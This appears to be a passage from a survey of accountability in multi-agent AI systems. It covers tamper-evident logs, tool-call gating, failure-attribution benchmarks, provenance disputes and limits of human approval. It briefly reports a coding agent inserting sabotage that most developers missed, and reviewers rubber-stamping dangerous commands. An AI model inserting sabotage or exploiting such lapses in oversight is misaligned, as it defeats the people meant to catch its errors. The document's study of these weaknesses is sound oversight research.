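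hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 5 contains the letter writer's brief, and somebody adds the missing exception to it after the complaint. The new text produces a different h₅, which no longer matches the value used to compute h₆, so the change is visible.

A person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. Signatures prevent this only if that person doesn't also hold the signing key. A provider that signs its own log could rewrite it and sign it again. The provider could make this much harder by regularly sending the latest hash to the agency or another outside party, which takes very little storage or effort.

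A signature cannot show that a log entry was true when the software wrote it, and signing an old log does not rule out earlier changes. Protection therefore has to start during the run. Very few of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared offered any such protection.

### Evidence from code, tool calls and marked text

*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three sets of results. All come from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and none is a complete audit of a working system.

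Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it, to show that agent software often lacks basic safeguards. It produced 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from a model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that such a tool cannot produce a trustworthy record. That does not necessarily follow, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it accurately.

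Many of the findings may also be false alarms. Agent Audit placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to give its extensions wide privileges. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but the 617 findings are better treated as places to check than as confirmed faults. Some of the projects are research code, such as Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour, so the scan is weak evidence about commercial products.

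#### A gate before each tool call

The evidence on delay is stronger. Aegis is a program that runs between an agent and its tools. Before each call, it extracts the text from the arguments, checks it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, these checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also writes the call, its output and the decision to a signed, hash-chained log.

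In other tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At these rates, a swarm that made 4,000 tool calls one after another would be delayed by about 33 seconds and produce about 48 false alarms. Reviewing those alarms could easily take longer than the delay itself. The 48 attacks are too few, and too carefully chosen, to show how well Aegis would work against an attacker who had studied it.

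At the letting agency, Aegis would have kept the recipient and text of every e-mail. Like the permission schemes, it could have stopped the wrong e-mail only if it had a formal rule about disputes and access to the tenants' status. Its log identifies the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain above it, so it only partly shows who was responsible. Adding the trace's parent IDs seems an obvious improvement, but this is harder when the agents run on different frameworks, which don't record events in a common format. Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem.

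#### Authorship without a log

Sometimes no log is available, for instance because someone has copied an answer into an e-mail or report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose marking the text itself. Each agent has a secret key, and as its model chooses each token, the software uses the key to make some choices slightly more likely. An auditor who holds all the keys can then measure how well each passage fits each agent:

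f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ xⱼ(a), for j = t to t + w − 1

In this formula, xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key, and f is the average of xⱼ(a) over the w tokens starting at t. The auditor moves this window through the text, looks for places where a different agent's average becomes the highest, and assigns each section to the agent with the highest average there.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Another test involved identifying which agent was responsible for a failed task from records with the agents' names removed. After the method reconstructed who wrote what, a separate analysis identified the right agent in about 21% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives. These figures are lower than in the first tests because knowing who wrote each passage often doesn't reveal who made the decisive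 mistake.

Every agent has to mark its text while writing, so someone who controls each model's choice of tokens must take part. The tests did not include an attacker trying to remove or forge the marks. The method also recovers only the order of passages in the final text, not which agent delegated to which. If the sender forwarded the tenant's letter unchanged, all of it would carry the letter writer's mark. The orchestrator's brief never reached the tenant, so nobody could tell from the letter that the brief lacked the exception.

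### When several companies hold the record

More often, the logs exist but no single company has them all. The letting agency has the ledger and the mail history, the provider has the orchestrator's trace, and the model developer has its own record of the model calls. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts warned that a human supervisor may see only the final output while another party controls the necessary logs. A company may even store evidence it cannot read, as with Codex's encrypted briefs.

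A shared trace ID is an easy partial remedy. OpenTelemetry traces are designed to cross process, network and security boundaries, so the agency's mail service could record the same ID as the provider's orchestrator. The ID would help the agency ask for the right records, but it would not oblige the provider to hand them over. The agency's contract would need to include a right to those records and set how long each company keeps its logs. Even then, a company that expects to be blamed has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Nian and colleagues also leave open how several companies can reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the evidence.

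The agency could at least find out what the provider records before it buys the assistant. Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure form called an Auditability Card, with six questions:

1. Which relevant actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
3. Which rules can software check?
4. How much of the responsibility chain is available?
5. What protects the record from changes?
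6. What happens when logs are missing?

In the example for Aegis, the answer to the fourth question is that the chain above the immediate agent is only partial, and the answer to the sixth is that there is no built-in recovery. A card takes little effort to complete, but the provider is describing its own system, so the agency could test the answers by asking for the log of a trial run and trying to trace one e-mail back to the original request.

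### Personal data in the log

A full log duplicates personal data. In the rent task, a tenant's name and debt would appear in the result of the ledger query, the ledger reader's report, the letter writer's brief, the draft and the e-mail. One trace could therefore hold five copies of details that the agency used to keep in a single ledger, and the engineers who maintain the assistant might be able to read them.

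Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the records that make a system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. One of their examples is a medical agent, which must be auditable because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but whose log may contain intimate information about patients.

Their suggested remedies include layered logs, role-based access, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The letting agency could keep an outer layer with the span IDs, agents, times and results of rule checks. The briefs and letters would go in an inner layer that only an investigator could open. This costs more to run than a single log, and someone has to decide who counts as an investigator.

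If the entries in a hash chain contain tenants' details, deleting a former tenant's data breaks the chain. The provider can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only its hashes in the chain. If the content is short and easy to guess, such as "disputed: yes", the software should add a secret random value before calculating the hash. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could try the few possible answers until one matched.

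Deletion also destroys evidence, because once the letters are gone, no one can tell whether a rule about late fees was followed. Within legal limits, the agency therefore has to weigh privacy against the need to keep evidence for as long as tenants may take to complain. It could reduce the conflict by recording less detail, such as "dispute check: passed" instead of the dispute file. That would show that the software ran the check, but not that the result was correct.

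Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit. Jenkins and colleagues sensibly suggest testing whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. The tenant should be able to find out why the demand arrived without learning what the other 13 tenants owe.

### Logs that are too long to read

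A person who spent ten seconds on each of a swarm's 4,000 tool calls would need about 11 hours to check them all. Jenkins and colleagues expect that the number of interacting parts may exceed what a human analyst can follow, and they suggest that oversight may need help from AI.

Much of the log is irrelevant to any particular complaint. The investigator can follow the parent IDs from the e-mail to the sender and the orchestrator, then find the letter writer through a link, if the provider recorded one. The investigator then has only three briefs and the clerk's request to read. Some companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is enough for measuring speed but may not include the disputed run.

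When nobody has complained, software can check every structural rule and show a person only the violations and the cases it can't decide. Most of the work is in writing the rules and recording the facts they need. The clerk's exception is easy to check if the ledger has a yes-or-no field for disputes, but much harder if staff type "tenant says the boiler charge is wrong" into a notes field, because software then has to interpret the sentence. Nian and colleagues list rules that depend on meaning among the unsolved problems.

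An AI model could read the notes and summarise the log, but it might omit important entries, as a sub-agent can when it reports to its orchestrator. The provider could require every statement in the summary to cite the span that supports it. A reviewer could then check those statements, but would still have to search the log for anything the summary omitted.

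## Finding which agent caused a failure

Suppose the letting agency has a complete record of the rent task: the clerk's request, the orchestrator's plan, all three briefs, every tool call and every e-mail. The record shows that the letter writer drafted a demand to a tenant who disputes the bill, that the sender sent it, and that nobody told either agent to leave anyone out. But it shows only what happened, and to name a cause, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if one of these steps had gone differently.

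### The decisive error

Failure attribution means finding which agent, at which step, caused a task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause through an imagined correction. For a run τ, Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. If agent i made a mistake at step t, τ(i,t) is the run as it would have gone with that mistake corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success:

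Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose the orchestrator dropped the clerk's exception when it wrote its plan at step 1, so the exception was missing from all its briefs. The letter writer saved the unwanted draft at step 5, and the sender sent it at step 7. Changing any of these steps would have spared the tenant the letter. The orchestrator made the decisive error because its step came first, even though the letter writer's mistake was the visible one.

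Blaming the earliest mistake is one convention. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable and take each agent's job into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent. Suppose the assistant had a fourth sub-agent that checked the drafts against the clerk's request, and it approved all 14. Under their rule, Zhang and colleagues would still blame the orchestrator, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. The provider should probably fix both. Because the two rules can blame different agents, scores under them are not directly comparable.

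### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether AI models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failed attempts at research questions from the benchmarks GAIA and AssistantBench. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the failures came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents that people designed.

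Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they identified the agent at fault, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and marked any label they were unsure of. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. To judge a failed web search, for example, they had to visit the websites and check whether the information was there.

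Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first that looked wrong. In a binary search, it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, then repeated this until one step was left. These are the averages across both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

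| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step, came from different methods. Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but the model tends to lose track of details when the log is long. The best step score was less than three percentage points above random guessing. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps, and a large swarm would leave a far longer log.

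The methods did better across many failures, where all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. That could help a provider decide which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help the tenant, whose complaint is about one run.

### Common kinds of failure

A provider with hundreds of failures may also want to know what kinds of mistakes its agents make. The MAST study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) set out to classify them. According to the summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it covers more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

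- faults in the system's design, such as sending work to the wrong agent
- misalignment between agents, such as communication breakdowns and conflicting objectives
- faults in verification, such as missing or inadequate checks

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that MAST classifies whole runs, so it cannot test whether a method finds the right step.

The rent task fits two of the categories. The exception never reached the agents that needed it, and nobody compared the drafts with the clerk's request. The missing comparison may be easier to fix, because a single check before sending would catch many different mistakes in the briefs.

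Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. Anthropic's game-building experiments only partly support this. Newer models avoided many of the conflicts that older models had, but they still made poor games.

### What raised the scores in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results of 2026. Using the model GLM-5.2, its method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. It beat seven other methods running on the same model.

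Newer models explain part of the improvement. The old binary search found the right step in 31.5% of cases with GLM-5.2 and 37.5% with Qwen3.8-Max, compared with about 14% for GPT-4o in 2025. (The averages differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.) The rest of the gain came from following how each step used earlier ones. DeFA works in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, such as a calculation to the search result it used.
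2. It picks out steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error.
4. It compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one Who&When failure, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieved one of the lists at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the system answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The retrieved list had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and included the eleventh film instead. DeFA traced the mistake to step 16 by following the links from step 19 back to step 12, where the retrieved list was correct.

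Deng and colleagues also removed the links showing how errors spread while keeping the same candidate steps. Step accuracy fell, which suggests that the links themselves help and the gain doesn't come only from more model calls.

DeFA scored higher still, 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step, on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark was built. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They therefore know the cause of each failure for certain, whereas the Who&When labels rest on expert judgement. But one inserted error seems to be much easier to find than the cause of a natural failure, where several mistakes are mixed together. Just reading the whole log identified 17.9% of the decisive steps on Who&When with GLM-5.2,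 but 69.7% on the newer sample. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

Fuller records also make attribution more accurate. Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its 184 failures. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs, tool records and agent settings. A method that could look up any part of the record found the right step in 30% of cases and the right agent in 66%. When it had only the outputs, it found the right step in 17% and the right agent in 54%. These results support letting customers read the briefs.

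The letting agency's mistake is also hard to find because it happened early, and an early planning mistake often looks harmless until much later. In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

None of these methods is reliable enough to decide a complaint. On natural failures, DeFA identifies the wrong step almost half the time. The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant had agreement scores of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The agency could use such a tool to choose which brief to read first, then have a person read it.

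### Replaying a run with one step changed

DeFA infers what a correction would have done, but an investigator can also test the correction directly. The software restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, replaces that step with a corrected version and continues the run. If the new run succeeds, the step was probably decisive.

Chen and colleagues used the log to pick steps likely to have caused the failure, then re-ran the system from those points. This replay method raised accuracy in identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, but accuracy in identifying the agent only from 65.9% to 66.7%. They think a full record already makes the agents' roles clear, so replay does little to help identify the agent.

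Testing every step would be expensive. Replaying a run of T steps from step t means running the T − t steps after it, so testing each step once takes

(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 = T(T − 1)/2 steps.

Replaying a 30-step run this way takes 435 steps, or 14.5 times the original work. For a swarm's 4,000 tool calls, it takes about eight million, or 2,000 times the original. An investigator therefore has to narrow the list of possible causes before replaying, and replay can't identify the real cause if the list leaves it out.

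Replay also needs a safe copy of everything the agents touched. The letting agency could not re-run the sender with its real mail account, because 14 tenants would receive another demand. The agency would need a dummy mail service, the ledger as it was that day, and the same version of each model. The developer may have withdrawn those versions.

Randomness weakens the result, because a model can give different answers to the same input. A replay may succeed by luck even if the corrected step made no difference. The investigator therefore has to repeat the replay with and without the correction and compare how often each version succeeds:

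effect of step t = P(success with step t corrected) − P(success with step t unchanged)

Suppose the tenant escapes the demand in nine of ten replays with the exception restored, and in two of ten without it. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is convincing even with so few runs. A result of six against four would not be convincing. Running ten replays of each version also takes 20 times as much compute as a single replay.

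The correction can bias the test. An investigator who rewrites the letter writer's brief might add both the exception and a list of the tenants it covers. The replay would then succeed partly because of the list, which the original orchestrator may not have had.

FAMAS, which Deng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both describe, takes advantage of the randomness by running a failed task many times and looking for behaviour that is more common in the failed runs. AgenTracer runs its replays in advance and uses them to train a small model, which then attributes failures from the log alone.

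### When no single correction is enough

Suppose the orchestrator's plan included the exception, but the orchestrator left it out of each brief separately. So the ledger reader didn't report who was disputing a bill, and the letter writer wasn't told to skip those people.

| Correction | What the letter writer has | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither the exception nor the disputes | The tenant receives a demand |
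| Ledger reader's brief only | The disputes, but no instruction to skip them | The tenant probably receives a demand |
| Letter writer's brief only | The exception, but no list of disputes | The tenant probably receives a demand |
| Both briefs | The exception and the disputes | The tenant receives nothing |

Neither correction is enough alone, so if the run continues after each one without further changes, no step passes the test for a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues' definition partly avoids this problem because it also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". On that reading, correcting the ledger reader's brief would also correct the letter writer's, and the failure would be attributed entirely to the earlier brief. But the later mistake would then be ignored, even though the provider needs to fix both.

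Here the orchestrator made both mistakes, so the investigator can still name it with confidence. If two agents had each lost half of the necessary information, a method that must name one agent would mislead the investigator. An alternative is to look for the smallest set of corrections that would have prevented the failure, although the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* instead lets experts record several defensible explanations of the same failure. It also questions benchmarks labeled entirely by automated methods, since logs and their causes can be complicated. Allowing several explanations seems closer to how a careful manager would report on the rent task, but it makes scoring harder because a method can be partly right.

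Defining the failure narrowly also helps. An investigator who treats the unwanted demand and the wrong late fee as one failure may find no single correction that fixes both.

### Teams created at run time

Two of these benchmarks cover teams that no human specified. All but one of the 127 systems in Who&When are teams that CaptainAgent assembled for a particular question, with names, instructions and tools suited to it. However, Zhang and colleagues kept only the final version of each team and its log, so the benchmark is little help for studying mistakes made while choosing the team. TraceElephant is a closer match to run-time creation. It includes 85 CaptainAgent failures with full inputs, and the decisive errors are spread across the run.

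Chen and colleagues' look-up method did about equally well on both kinds of team, finding the right step in 30.6% of CaptainAgent's failures and 30.8% of Magentic-One's. This is mildly encouraging, although CaptainAgent's runs were shorter, averaging 20.5 model calls to Magentic-One's 29.3. Both benchmarks also use questions with a correct answer, and neither tests office tasks where the system does acceptable work for the wrong person, or swarms of hundreds of agents.

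### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

People may also want to trace the origin of a success. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems with a $1 million prize each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours to read them all.

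The dispute is about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been collaborating on closely related problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex.

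Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions, and says he received no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data, and that he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that it later connected the rumour to the pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, although it thinks this unlikely.

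A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. The two statements are compatible. The later statement covers August, when the pair made their main advance, but not the earlier months of the project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts.

Similarities between the proofs don't settle the matter. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says its separate Euler proof used a very different one. The resemblance could come from a common source, since both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster found it suspicious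 that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, which few others were attempting. But OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, so some would have tried that one anyway.

The pair's work could have reached the proof by several routes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible route | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|
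| An agent read the drafts during the run | Every file and web page the agents opened, including those in the Euler effort |
| A person passed on a hint | Every prompt with its author and time, and staff messages about the rumour |
| The drafts entered the training data | A dated list of the data used for each version of the model, and the pair's Codex session records and privacy settings |

An ordinary trace covers only the first route and part of the second. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Those should include the later prompts, because staff gave the agents the Euler solution and used Codex to combine useful ideas from different groups. The prompts would not show what the model had learned in training. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and switched the agents to a newer version during the run, so the training records would have to cover each version.

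*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on content from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. If the pair's accounts were excluded and the records confirm that OpenAI respected this, the question of whether it trained on their drafts is largely settled. If not, an outside auditor could search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts and publish only the result, without exposing other users' data or OpenAI's methods. The search would find copies more easily than paraphrases, and data with names removed would be harder to trace back to a person.

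Even finding a draft in the training data would not prove that it affected the solution. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model without the draft and run the agents again, probably several times because results vary between runs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", so a full replay is unlikely. Showing that the drafts never entered the training data would be much cheaper if OpenAI kept a reliable list of that data.

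## Human oversight when no one can watch every agent

Logs and replays help only after the tenant has complained. To prevent the wrong demand, the clerk would have had to notice the missing exception while the assistant was still working, and it may have worked for only a few minutes. One person could perhaps watch three sub-agents that closely, but not 300.

### How many agents one person can follow

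Span of control is a management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI, where it means the number of agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect it to vary with the task, because critical work justifies closer and more expensive supervision. Most available figures show how many agents people run rather than how many they supervise well.

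For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. Eight usually ran three, and most worked with two to four. The team then built a dashboard that shows which agents have finished, stalled or need an answer, and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them. But their sense of control did not change significantly, rising from 3.94 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. One participant admitted being less likely to inspect the work deeply.

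Some people run more than the usual two to four agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of OpenAI's usage data in which 28.6% of the company's workers regularly oversaw five or more agents at once. These workers know the tools unusually well, and the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) repeats Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11am, which is an anecdote but fits the usual range.

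The developers in these studies generally started their own sessions and knew what each was for, but the clerk did not choose the three sub-agents and may not know they exist. An orchestrator takes over coordinating them, which should let one person run more agents, but only the clerk can say whether the result is what the clerk wanted.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. It describes reviewers who trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and start approving by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Many companies avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

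### Where the clerk could have stepped in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set controls in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it live and review its work afterwards. Live monitoring can mean approving each action or waiting for an alert, so the clerk can intervene at five points.

| Point | What the clerk must see | Would it have caught the missing exception? |
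|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | The rules that the software enforces | Yes, if one of them bars demands to tenants who dispute a bill |
| Approval of the plan | The three briefs or the list of recipients | Probably, if the plan is that detailed |
| Approval of single actions | Each letter and the tenant's dispute status | Possibly, if the clerk reads all 14 |
| Alerts during the run | Whatever the software flags | Only if a rule compares the letters with the disputes |
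| Review of the result | The sent letters and the ledger | Possibly, but the tenant already has the demand |

Limits are the only one of the five that works equally well for three agents and 300, because nobody has to attend to them during the run. They include restrictions on each sub-agent's credentials and on whom it may write to. But somebody has to write each rule before the task begins. The agency can do that for a standing policy on disputed bills, but not for every exception a clerk might type into a request.

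Approving a plan takes more attention, but users seem to give it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Part of the gap must exist because users may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach, while most single commands are harmless. Still, users review a plan once, before the agent acts and while the request is fresh in their minds.

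Someone reviewing a plan can only catch a mistake that appears in it. "Read the ledger, draft the demands, send them" would look right to the clerk. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) suggests interactive dry runs, which preview the whole workflow before the agent carries it out. A dry run of the rent task could list the 14 people about to receive a demand, which would give the clerk a fair chance of spotting the one who shouldn't be on the list.

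### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on human approval concerns single actions. Claude Code traditionally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's August 2026 figures put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

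Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked no loss, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it published the result while making automatic approval the default. But neither point easily explains why refusals fell during a session, and the drop fits the idea that repeated requests wear people down.

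Many users had already stopped reading the requests or turned them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where failures often produce an error message, but the demand to the wrong tenant looked exactly like the other 13.

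### Alerts and finished work

An alert would direct the clerk to the right letter, but people don't always act on alerts. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Reviewing finished work is difficult for a related reason. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five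 out of five.

People with stronger programming skills found more of the defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A visible failure made them more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, but these numbers are too small to rely on.

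The unwanted demand is a silent defect of the same kind. It has the right name, address and layout, and a clerk who checks that 14 letters went out will find 14. The clerk would find the problem only by comparing the letters with the list of disputes.

Better displays may not be enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for following agents' work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the run because reviewing outputs misses errors. It is well supported that output review misses errors, but the case for supervising during the run is weaker, because Anthropic's testers did this and missed most of the dangerous commands.

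### What 163,487 Reddit posts can show

Mittal and colleagues studied agent failures that users described online. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds.

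The most common problem, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction, which would include the clerk's lost exception, came second at 13.0%. Only 42 reports, or 0.6%, concerned "unsanctioned delegation", in which an agent starts unnecessary sub-agents or gives them excessive permissions.

The study counts posts and cannot show how many tasks went well, so none of these figures is a failure rate. People are more likely to post about something frustrating or strange, and programmers dominate the communities. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers had identified in a test sample. The 0.6% figure is especially hard to interpret, because users who never see the sub-agents cannot report that there were too many. The tenant would appear in this data only if they knew that an AI agent had sent the letter and complained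 about it on one of the eight forums.

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also surveyed 73 experienced users from inside and outside the company. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. The kinds rated more serious were generally rated less noticeable, with a correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Unsanctioned delegation was among those rated both serious and hard to notice.

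This combination is worrying, but the evidence for it is opinion. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and almost half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. The survey shows what experienced users fear they would miss, whereas the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows what people do miss. The survey's ranking was also almost completely unrelated to the ranking by Reddit counts, which is a good reason not to treat those counts as a measure of how common each failure is.

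### Asking for approval only where it matters

If people approve requests carelessly when they see too many, the obvious remedy is to send fewer and choose them better. Tomašev and colleagues describe several properties of a task that could guide the choice, including criticality (how important the task is and how bad a failure would be), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects), and verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome). They give drafting an e-mail as an example of a reversible action and sending one to an outsider as an example of an irreversible one. The rent task should have paused before that second step.

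| Step | Criticality | Reversibility | Verifiability | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | Low | Nothing to undo | Easy | No approval |
| Save 14 drafts | Low | Staff can delete them | Easy if the ledger records disputes | No approval |
| Send 14 demands | Moderate | Nobody can unsend them | Easy if the list shows disputes | One approval for the whole list |
| Begin an eviction | High | Difficult | Requires judgement | A person decides each case |

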